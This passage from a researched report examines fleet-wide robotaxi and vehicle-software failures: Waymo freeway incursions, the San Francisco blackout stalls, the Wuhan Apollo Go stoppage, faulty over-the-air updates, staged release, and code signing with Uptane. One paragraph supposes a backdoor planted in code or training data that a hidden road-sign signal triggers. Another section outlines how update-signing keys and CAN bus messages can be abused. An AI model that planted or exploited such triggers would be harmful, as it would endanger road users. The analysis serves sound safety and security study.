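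The freeway record is worse. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents in April, then lifted the restriction once it had improved how its cars handled planned closures. In May seven cars entered construction lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and between 16 and 29 June it gave every car new software that was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

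Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and public rides came back in late July, as Popa reported. But Waymo had not solved the problem, and by October the incursions had resumed. Waymo listed 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, compared with 13 in the 38 days ending on 18 May. The two counts may not be equally complete, and the rate per mile could have fallen if the cars drove more freeway miles in the autumn.

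### California's order

On 6 November 2026, a day after the three cars entered the closure on US 101, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind police who were holding back traffic and tried to pass them, briefly using the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that an officer had to swerve in front of it to make it slow down. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, which would not have happened if Waymo had stopped freeway driving after the first of these incidents, as it did within a day of the Bay Area incursions in May.

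California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from all freeways in the state on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV told KQED that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents of 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

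Waymo told reporters that the US 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reported. That description fits a single car's mistake better than three cars entering one closure. Even so, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel and continued to offer rides on ordinary streets.

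Waymo can take every car off freeways with one decision, which no authority could do with human drivers who misread closures. This is a safeguard, but someone has to use it. Waymo did so itself in April and May 2026, while in November the process began with a regulator, after a video of the police incident had spread widely online.

### Cruise's recall of 2023

No one was seriously hurt in the incidents that led to Waymo's recalls from 2024 to mid-2026. An earlier crash involving Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was more serious. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then braked. The car's software misread the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, as it was designed to do after one, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

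California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, and Cruise halted its driverless service across the country two days later. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars. The case bears on the third step of the containment argument, that a failing machine comes to a safe stop. Pulling over was Cruise's way of reaching a minimal risk condition, but here it would have been far safer for the car to stay where it was.

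All 950 cars had the defect, but only one is known to have dragged anyone. Cruise estimated in its filing that, without a correction, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for any one car, but a fleet driving 100 million miles a year should expect one to ten such collisions annually.

### What the crash rates measure

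Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. According to the latest company figures Potter cites, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, measured over miles driven without a human at the wheel. Waymo calculates these figures itself and has an interest in them, but the differences are so large that moderate errors in the comparison wouldn't reverse them.

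NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board have both opened inquiries into a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Claims Journal reported. The crash figures leave out most of what led to the recent recalls, because a car that passes a school bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crash. Freeways probably make up a small part of those miles, since Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has suspended them twice since.

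A crash rate is also an average, and the example of the 4,000-car fleet showed that an average helps little in estimating how bad the worst day could be.

The average crash rate still matters a great deal in deciding whether such a fleet is worth having. Waymo's figures imply about five serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. A shared failure would have to cause about 95 more over that distance to make the fleet as dangerous as human drivers, and none of Waymo's recalls followed anywhere near that many.

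## San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026: fleets that stopped in traffic

The defects behind Waymo's recalls affected only a few cars at a time. But in San Francisco in December 2025, and again in Wuhan in March 2026, many cars had the same problem on the same evening and stopped in the road.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

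Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may also send a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can go, and wait at the junction for an answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state, that the answer usually comes promptly. The first lights failed around noon, and by Waymo's account its cars worked well for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back because the power had failed at its own facilities too. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

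At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the blacked-out area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. That is almost two per car, though Waymo didn't say how many different cars stopped. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo pointed out that the count includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as cars stuck in a jam. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

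Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted. Each lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total, and possibly several times that. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo would not even say how many stops there were, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later.

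### What the city recorded

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the fullest account of the effects. The agency, which runs the city's buses and trams, wrote it on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well. It counted 42 separate reports about driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven cases a stalled Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes.

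Fire department records identify three emergencies that Waymos disrupted:

- At 2:20 pm the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it before other units could get in.
- An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm, came up against a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. The filing gives no outcome for the patient.
- Firefighters set out for a building fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 pm, and a Waymo blocked one of the units coming to join them. The city had sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area that same minute. At 5:53 pm a dispatcher who wanted the car moved was still on hold with Waymo.

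The last two happened in the hour before Waymo suspended its service, so an earlier suspension might have prevented them. The first is harder to reconcile with Waymo's account because it came more than two hours before the surge in requests.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to it and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were also answering about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. The city had a similar problem on a smaller scale on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting effective help and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

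Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four. The city thinks its counts are too low because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also accepts that it can't clearly separate the problems caused by the cars from those caused by the blackout, and human drivers were stuck in the same traffic.

Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Suspending service prevents new trips, but a car already on the road may still have to cross several dark junctions to reach its depot.

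The loss of mobile service may also have contributed. The blackout knocked out cellular service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes the problem to the surge of requests and doesn't mention lost connections, so it is unclear whether some cars would have been stranded even with enough agents on duty.

### Why ordinary staffing fails

A small example shows how quickly such a queue can form. In it, 10 agents support 430 cars, the same ratio that Waymo reported in February 2026, and each request takes an agent one minute. On an ordinary day each car needs help once every two hours, so the team receives about 3.6 requests a minute and can handle ten. If the requests arrive at random, only about one in 240 has to wait, and the agents are idle nearly two-thirds of the time.

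Then a blackout hits the district where 200 of the cars are driving, and each now drives for only five minutes before it reaches a junction where it needs help from an agent. The ten agents still handle ten cars a minute, so each car gets help once every 20 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, one with an agent and 14 waiting. At any moment, about 50 cars are moving and 150 are stopped at dark junctions.

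Ten agents can look after about 60 such cars. Beyond that, a serious queue forms abruptly, and each additional car lengthens it by one. Serving all 200 would take at least 34 agents, most of whom would be idle on a normal day. Making the cars request help less often is much cheaper. If each car did so only once every half hour, the original ten agents could answer most requests immediately.

Apart from the staffing ratio, these numbers are invented, since Waymo hasn't published how many requests came in or how many agents were working that evening. The example also leaves out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case, because the car at the front of a jam could be the last to get an answer.

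### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it adopted the confirmation rule early in its deployment, out of extra caution, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. Human checks took little effort when few cars were on the road, but by December 2025 the fleet had grown too large for the rule.

Waymo then gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By the end of January 2026, it could also mark a whole region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and an alert warned staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly rose. Sending fewer requests is the easy remedy in the queue example. It reduces safety if agents were catching real mistakes, but the filings don't include the number of times an agent told a car to wait, so outsiders can't judge how much safety the old rule provided.

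These fixes should help in the next blackout. After an earthquake, the cars might instead need remote help with rubble, smoke or fire hoses, and a map of dead traffic lights wouldn't help with those. The city therefore asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with public agencies, and data on where and how long cars stop. In response to the commission's questions, Waymo said the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who studies automated vehicles, agreed with the city on one point, arguing in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance.

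### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go cars in Wuhan stopped without a blackout. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, the city's police began to receive reports of the cars blocking roads, and traffic officers went out with Apollo Go staff, Caixin Global reported. Some cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

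A traffic officer said 100 or more robotaxis had stopped, in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Wuhan fleet had more than 1,000 cars at the last count, so roughly a tenth of it stopped. Nobody has explained why the rest didn't. Some would have been parked or charging at that hour, and the fault may have affected only part of the fleet.

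One passenger, Lu Guanggu, described the evening to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app showed the trip as still in progress, and customer service didn't pick up. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car moved off the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

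The emergency button worked for only some passengers. One reached an agent in under half a minute, was told there was a network fault and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time. That passenger reached customer service only after more than 20 calls, and rescue staff still took a long time to arrive, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

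The police said passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt. Wang reported that online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars. Both accounts can be true if the collisions were minor, but a car stopped in a fast lane at night could easily have caused a more serious one.

### The cause is still unpublished

The police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", which rules out very little. Most of the press settled on the more specific explanation that the cars lost contact with Baidu's back end, which triggered the minimal risk condition, and each car stopped where it was. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary written a hundred days later, presents this as established fact.

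The evidence for a network fault is decent but indirect. Passengers heard about one from the cars and customer service. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped together. But a working server could also stop many cars at once by sending out a faulty message or setting, and a passenger could not tell which had happened.

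Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the findings of its investigation. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. Without that information, other operators can't check their own systems for the same weakness.

| | San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Wuhan, 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Power cut darkened traffic lights | "System failure", details unpublished |
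| What the cars lacked | Answers from overloaded remote staff | Probably the link to the back end |
| Cars involved | 829 in the area, with 1,593 stops | About 100 stopped |
| Long delays reported | Ambulance 40 minutes late | Passenger's trip took nearly two hours |
| Injuries | None in the city's or Waymo's filing | None, according to police |
| Service resumed | Next day in most areas | Partly, after about four months |

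If the press account is right, extra staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco but done little in Wuhan, where the cars couldn't contact staff at all. San Francisco also had about five hours of warning between the first traffic signals going dark and the surge in requests, which was long enough to take the cars off the road. In Wuhan, the cars reportedly stopped suddenly, with no build-up.

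Cruise had lost contact with its cars in San Francisco four years earlier. Wired reported in July 2022 that nearly 60 Cruise cars had stopped over about 90 minutes one night in June after losing contact with a company server. That May, the company had lost contact with its whole fleet for about 20 minutes. In the months before August 2023, city officials documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

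### The pause on permits and the new standard

Apollo Go suspended all its rides in Wuhan on 1 April. The Chinese government then stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the pause also stopped companies from expanding their fleets or starting new test projects, and that local governments had to tighten their safety reviews. The pause applied to Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide too, although their cars had not stalled in Wuhan.

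The pause ended in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reported that Momenta, another Chinese developer, received a licence that month to test robotaxis in Shenzhen. Apollo Go's cars returned to Wuhan at the beginning of August, but only in three districts away from the busiest part of the city. In one of them, Caidian, users could place an order but no car accepted it, FintecDaily reported.

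China was already writing its first mandatory safety standard for such vehicles. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) summarises an early draft, which limited remote assistance at Level 4 to situations that the car can't handle, such as collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests. According to 数智研究社, the June version also requires the car to respond reasonably with its own onboard system when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids it to leave the problem to remote staff. If press reports of the Wuhan failure are correct, this clause addresses it directly.

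The government approved the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, as Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) also noted. The official summary in 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) mentions requirements for when a car must trigger its minimal risk strategy and how it must carry out that strategy, but doesn't mention lost communications. According to TechNode, the government has since published the final text, which covers remote assistance. Neither account confirms that the June clause survived in the same words.

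Shanghai's stricter rules for test and demonstration vehicles took effect on 30 October 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide, lists two that matter in a mass stoppage. An operator must send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes, and one remote safety officer may look after at most three cars. At one officer for three cars, the 200 cars in the queue example's blackout would have 67 officers, about twice as many as needed. Each Waymo agent covers far more cars, but the ratios aren't directly comparable because the agents mostly answer questions, while safety officers watch over the cars.

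### Why a safe stop can become dangerous

How dangerous a stopped car is depends partly on what the other cars are doing. A single car stopped in a lane is usually just a nuisance, because other drivers go round it and a recovery crew can come for it within the hour. The third step of the containment argument relies on this, but an engineer who tests one car at a time won't see how the other cars affect the danger.

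Stops also last longer when many cars stop at once. Suppose a company has ten recovery crews in a city, and each needs half an hour to reach and clear one car. If 100 cars are stranded, the average car blocks the road for 2 hours and 45 minutes, and the last one is cleared after five hours. These figures are optimistic, because the crews have to drive through the jams that the cars have caused. A company can easily meet Shanghai's 15-minute rule for one car, but would need far more crews to meet it for 100.

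The longer a car stands in a live lane, the more likely someone is to run into it. If each stop carries a small risk of a serious collision, 100 stops of nearly three hours carry far more than 100 times the risk of one half-hour stop. Stopped cars can also delay the ambulances and fire engines behind them, and those delays don't appear in any crash statistics.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Mexico Business News, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." San Francisco had 829 robotaxis in the blackout, and almost all of their stops ended with the car driving away by itself. The result would have been much worse if the cars had been unable to move again. A later section covers models of a whole city with cars stranded this way.

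### Stopping anyway, or pulling over

There are still good reasons for a car to stop where it is. A car whose sensors or computer are unreliable may kill someone if it keeps moving, while a stationary car mostly causes delay. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily described the Wuhan stop as a safeguard that had probably worked as designed. Stopping is also the simplest emergency response, which makes it the easiest to verify. Pulling over can go badly wrong, as it did in 2023 when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

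These reasons are strongest when the car itself is faulty. A car that has only lost its connection still has working cameras, an onboard computer and presumably a stored map. A minimal risk condition does not have to be a stop in the car's current lane, and Zhu told Wang that a disconnected car should ideally pull over to the roadside. On an elevated road without a shoulder, it would have to drive on to the next exit, which a car able to carry passengers through Wuhan ought to manage without help.

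A sensible rule might therefore depend on what has failed. After losing contact, a car could keep driving for a few minutes in case the link comes back, then leave the main road and park. It would stop in its lane only if its sensors, brakes or computer were failing. The operator could also make lost connections rarer by giving each car two mobile networks and keeping backup servers ready. An analyst who spoke to Wang called for a review of redundancy in all these layers.

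Pulling over uses much of the same software as normal driving, so it helps least when that software caused the fleet's failure. A bad update could break both. Pulling over is also much harder to verify than a halt, because the car has to change lanes, judge gaps and recognise a legal place to stop. If 100 cars leave an elevated road by the same few exits, some will have no room to stop because other robotaxis will already have filled the kerb.

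Letting cars drive without a connection also makes it harder to stop the whole fleet in an emergency. If a company discovers a dangerous defect, or suspects that someone has broken into its servers, it may want every car to stop immediately, but cars that are out of contact won't receive the order. A time limit on independent driving, such as ten minutes, would reduce this risk and still let most cars get off an elevated road before they had to park.

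## Updates that disabled cars, and how updates are checked

Baidu has not explained what stopped its cars in Wuhan, and a faulty update is one possibility. In two earlier cases, carmakers told NHTSA that their over-the-air updates had made private cars unsafe. Each withdrew its update within about a day, and neither knew of any injuries.

### Tesla, October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to owners who were trying out Full Self-Driving (Beta), an unfinished version of its driver-assistance system. By the next morning, some owners had reported false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason. Tesla stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) that the release had reached 11,728 cars.

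The fault was in the communication between two chips. In some parked modes, one chip sleeps to save power. After it woke, the two could fail to communicate properly, and the neural networks that process video then ran less regularly. The networks sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle, probably as if it were coming towards the car, and this triggered the emergency brakes.

Within hours Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not installed it. On the others it restored older software or temporarily switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening, tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla counted 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes.

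The beta testers were a small share of Tesla's customers, so the fault apparently never reached most owners. But the testers were driving more than 11,000 cars on public roads.

### Jeep, October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep offered an update to owners of the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. That weekend, owners reported error messages, stranded cars and sudden losses of power while driving, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (Bell, 2025).

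The update changed the telematics box, which handles the car's wireless connection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) explains that incomplete communication between this box and the hybrid control processor could make the processor reset. If that happened on the road, the car could lose drive power without warning.

Jeep cancelled the update and sent out an automatic rollback to the previous version on Saturday evening. To receive it, a car had to be switched on for at least ten minutes somewhere with good mobile coverage. Some dealers didn't know the update was to blame, Bell reported, and some owners had their cars towed.

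The recall covers 24,238 cars, but the filing doesn't include the number that lost power. By 14 October NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. The manufacturer, FCA US, had 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records that might be related, the earliest from the day of the release. FCA US knew of no accidents. Its safety office opened an investigation only on 14 October, three days after the first correction and the same day NHTSA called about the complaints.

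Going back to the old software was safe because the update hadn't repaired anything critical (Hurd, 2025, *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes*). If the update had fixed a security flaw, Jeep would have had to bring the flaw back to get the cars moving. A permanent remedy was still pending on 23 October, when FCA US told dealers not to sell the affected cars (*New Safety Recall Advanced Communication*, 2025).

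### CrowdStrike, July 2024

A much larger update failure hit office computers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent a new data file to the Windows version, and computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC.

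Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. It grounded flights, forced broadcasters off the air and left people without access to healthcare or banking, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download anything, so staff had to repair them by hand. It took about ten days for 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online. A robotaxi with a fault like this would also need a technician to come to it, possibly in the middle of a road.

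CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the file's format, which had 21 fields, and the program on each computer, which supplied only 20 values. The tests and earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read a value for it. The July file required a specific value in that field, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

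CrowdStrike had released that program in stages in February, starting with its own staff and early adopters, but this hadn't revealed the mismatch. It then sent the data file to everyone at once because it treated such files as configuration rather than code and wanted them to go out quickly.

Fleet operators also have fast channels of this kind. Waymo restricted where all its cars could drive on the day of the San Antonio flood, and Jeep's first correction changed what its filing calls "backend policy". A bad map or server setting could therefore reach a whole fleet within minutes, even if the operator releases its driving software slowly.

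| | Tesla, 2021 | Jeep, 2025 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | False collision warnings and braking | Loss of drive power | Computers crashed |
| Machines reached | 11,728 | 24,238 | About 8.5 million |
| First reports | Next morning | Same day | Within 78 minutes |
| Withdrawn | Within about a day | Next evening | After 78 minutes |
| Known injuries | None | None | – |

### Releasing an update in stages

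CrowdStrike now releases its data files in stages too. For a fleet of cars, a staged release might go like this:

1. Engineers run the new software in simulation, including scenes that earlier versions handled badly.
2. They install it in test vehicles with trained staff on board.
3. They send it to a small share of the fleet, often called the canary group, after the birds that warned miners of gas.
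4. They wait while those cars send back data, and compare them with cars that still have the old version.
5. If nothing looks wrong, they send it to larger and larger groups, with another wait after each.
6. If something does look wrong, they stop and return the updated cars to the previous version, which is called a rollback.

Some devices can also roll back an update by themselves. They keep the old version in a second block of memory and return to it if the new one fails to start. This would have been little help in a Jeep that started normally and then lost power on the road.

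To see how much staging helps, suppose a new release has a fault that appears once in every 10,000 vehicle-hours, and a fleet has 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. If every car gets the release at once, the fleet drives 40,000 hours and has about four faults a day. If 1% of the fleet gets it first, those 40 cars drive 400 hours a day and have about one fault every 25 days.

Suppose also that, with either the full or the small release, engineers recognise the problem at the third fault and need one more day to withdraw the release. During that day, the full release causes about four more faults and the small one almost none. The second half of the table repeats the calculation for a fault that is a thousand times more common.

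| Fault appears once per | Release goes to | Third fault after | Faults before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 vehicle-hours | Whole fleet | 18 hours | 7 |
| 10,000 vehicle-hours | 1% | 75 days | 3 |
| 10 vehicle-hours | Whole fleet | About a minute | About 4,000 |
| 10 vehicle-hours | 1% | About 2 hours | About 43 |

A small first group is therefore most useful against common faults. It prevents only four of the seven occurrences of the rare fault, though it would prevent more if diagnosis were slow. If engineers needed 30 days after the third occurrence to diagnose the problem, the full release would cause about 123 occurrences and the small release about four.

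No company is likely to hold an update at 1% of the fleet for 75 days. If it waits only a week, there is about a three-in-four chance that the 40 cars show no fault and the company expands the release. A second week, at 10% of the fleet, adds 28,000 hours of driving and raises the chance of having seen at least three faults over the two weeks to about 60%. This is a good reason to expand in several steps instead of going straight from 1% to the whole fleet.

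Owner complaints would be a poor way to detect a faulty update that had gone only to a small first group of cars. Tesla's 39 reports came from 11,728 cars, so if Tesla had begun with 1% of them, the same reporting rate would probably have produced no reports in those two days. With 1% of the Jeeps, NHTSA would have received about two complaints instead of about 200. A company that releases updates in stages has to rely mostly on data that the cars send automatically, such as how often they brake hard with nothing ahead.

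### What staging misses

Staging works only if the fault appears in the first groups before the rest of the fleet gets the release. A fault triggered by a date appears in every updated car at once, however slowly the release spread. For example, GPS satellites have long broadcast the week number in a counter that returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, most recently in April 2019. Software that mishandles the reset could work for years and then fail in every car at the same time.

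Faults triggered by rare scenes often get through too. The update behind Waymo's school-bus recall had been in most of the fleet for about a week before the first known incident. Which cars get an update first also matters, since engineers will learn almost nothing about snow from cars in Phoenix.

Some problems appear only when many cars have the new software, so even perfect monitoring of the first group to receive it would miss them. If an update doubled how often each car requested help from remote staff, 40 cars would barely lengthen the queue, but 4,000 might overwhelm the staff, as happened in San Francisco.

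Someone could also plant a fault that only a hidden signal triggers, such as a certain mark on a road sign. The first group of cars to get the update would drive normally because they hadn't encountered the signal, and monitoring them for longer wouldn't reveal the fault. The company would have to find the planted code or training data before release.

Staging also creates a risk when an update closes a security hole, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the hole and exploit it in cars still waiting for the update. A company might reasonably shorten the waits in that case, but this would increase the risk that CrowdStrike took, of a faulty update reaching many machines before anyone notices the fault.

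### Protecting updates from forgery

Careful testing doesn't protect cars if an outsider can send them software directly. Carmakers try to prevent this with code signing, which lets a car reject any release that wasn't signed with the company's secret key. The company signs a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character.

*Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (Halder, Ghosal and Conti, 2019) reports that Tesla introduced code signing after researchers took remote control of a Model S through its Wi-Fi connection.

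A signature alone doesn't prevent every attack. An old release still has a valid signature, so an attacker could resend a version with a known vulnerability. Halder and colleagues therefore want cars to check that an update is fresh as well as genuine. An attacker could also block new releases, so that a car keeps running old software without detecting that it is out of date. If the company signs everything with one key, anyone who steals that key can sign any software.

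Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and Southwest Research Institute designed Uptane to close these gaps. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

- Root lists the keys that the other roles may use, so the company can replace a stolen one. It can require several people to sign.
- Targets signs the list of approved files and their hashes.
- Snapshot signs the version numbers of the current lists, which stops an attacker from mixing old lists with new ones.
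- Timestamp signs a short notice of the latest snapshot. The notice soon expires, so a car can tell if someone is holding updates back.

Uptane also separates the approval of software from the decision to install it. An image repository holds the approved files, and the company keeps the approval keys offline. A director repository specifies which of those files each car should install. Its keys must be online because it responds to cars continuously, and this makes them easier to steal. The car's main computer accepts a file only if the image repository lists it as approved and the director repository lists it for that car.

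An attacker who takes over the director could therefore make cars install an unsuitable mix of genuine files, which might disable the cars, but could not add a malicious file without also having the offline keys. Some of a car's smaller computers are less protected because they cannot run the full check. They verify only the director's signature and rely on the main computer for the rest.

Code signing and Uptane can't stop a bad file that the company itself has approved. The Tesla, Jeep and CrowdStrike updates were all genuine. If an intruder alters the software before the company signs it, every car will accept the altered version as genuine.

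### What the rules require

The main international rule on vehicle software updates is UN Regulation 156 (2021), which covers road vehicles and farm vehicles but not robots. To sell vehicles under it, a maker needs a certificate for its system of managing updates, which is valid for up to three years. The maker must know which vehicles an update is meant for and check that it is compatible with them. It must also identify effects on other systems, protect updates from tampering, test the software and keep records.

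For over-the-air updates, the maker must also tell the user what the update does, ensure that the vehicle has enough power to finish installing it, and prevent driving during the installation if that could be unsafe.

Authorities check compliance with the regulation by audit. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency examines the maker's management system and interviews the people involved, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. In the EU, the regulation began to apply to new vehicle types in July 2022 and to new complete vehicles in July 2026. In both cases, it applies where the maker's updates affect characteristics that the authorities approved. A companion rule, Regulation 155, covers cybersecurity.

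The regulation's text on update systems doesn't mention staged release. Its rollback rule covers only a "failed or interrupted update", after which a vehicle must be able to restore the old version or reach a safe state. The faulty Tesla and Jeep updates, however, installed successfully and caused problems afterwards. The duty to identify an update's effects on other systems is more relevant to the Jeep case, where a change to the wireless unit made a different computer reset. But a maker with an approved process for finding such effects could still miss one.

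China involves its regulators in individual updates. In February 2025, two government bodies issued a joint notice on product approval, recalls and over-the-air updates for cars with driver assistance, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates* reported that updates related to autonomous driving now need regulatory approval.

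Chinese draft rules from August 2025 would also require companies to file and thoroughly test an update before sending it, and would forbid them to use updates to hide defects, according to Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates took effect on 1 January 2026, according to GII, a seller of market research. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* notes that the city of Chongqing's own law on automated vehicles, in force since November 2026, also governs software updates.

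The United States relies mainly on recalls. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and generally don't need permission to send an update. But NHTSA wrote in a statement quoted by InsideEVs that a carmaker must also file a recall notice if an update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. This rule requires the carmaker to explain a faulty update afterwards, but sets no conditions on its release. The public knows in detail what went wrong in the Teslas and Jeeps but still doesn't know what happened in Wuhan.

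Requiring approval in advance might stop a badly tested update, but it could also delay the fix. Tesla began sending its correction about a day and a half after the faulty release. If a regulator had needed a week to approve it, some owners might have spent that week without automatic emergency braking. Regulators could avoid this delay by letting makers return to a previously approved version without new approval, which would have been enough to get the Jeeps back on the road.

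## The Jeep Cherokee hack of 2015 and remote control of a moving car

Code signing protects the software updates a carmaker sends to its cars. But a modern car also has a mobile connection, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a music player, and an outsider who gets in through one of those may not need the update system. Researchers first showed this on ordinary, human-driven cars.

### The first attacks, 2010 and 2011

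A car contains dozens of small computers that run the brakes, engine, locks and other parts. Most of them communicate over a CAN bus (controller area network), a shared wire on which every computer receives every message. The messages carry no proof of who sent them, so the brake computer can't distinguish a genuine command from a false one.

In 2010, Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected a computer to this network in a real car. They could apply or release individual brakes no matter what the driver did. Critics replied that anyone who could plug into a car could also cut its brake lines.

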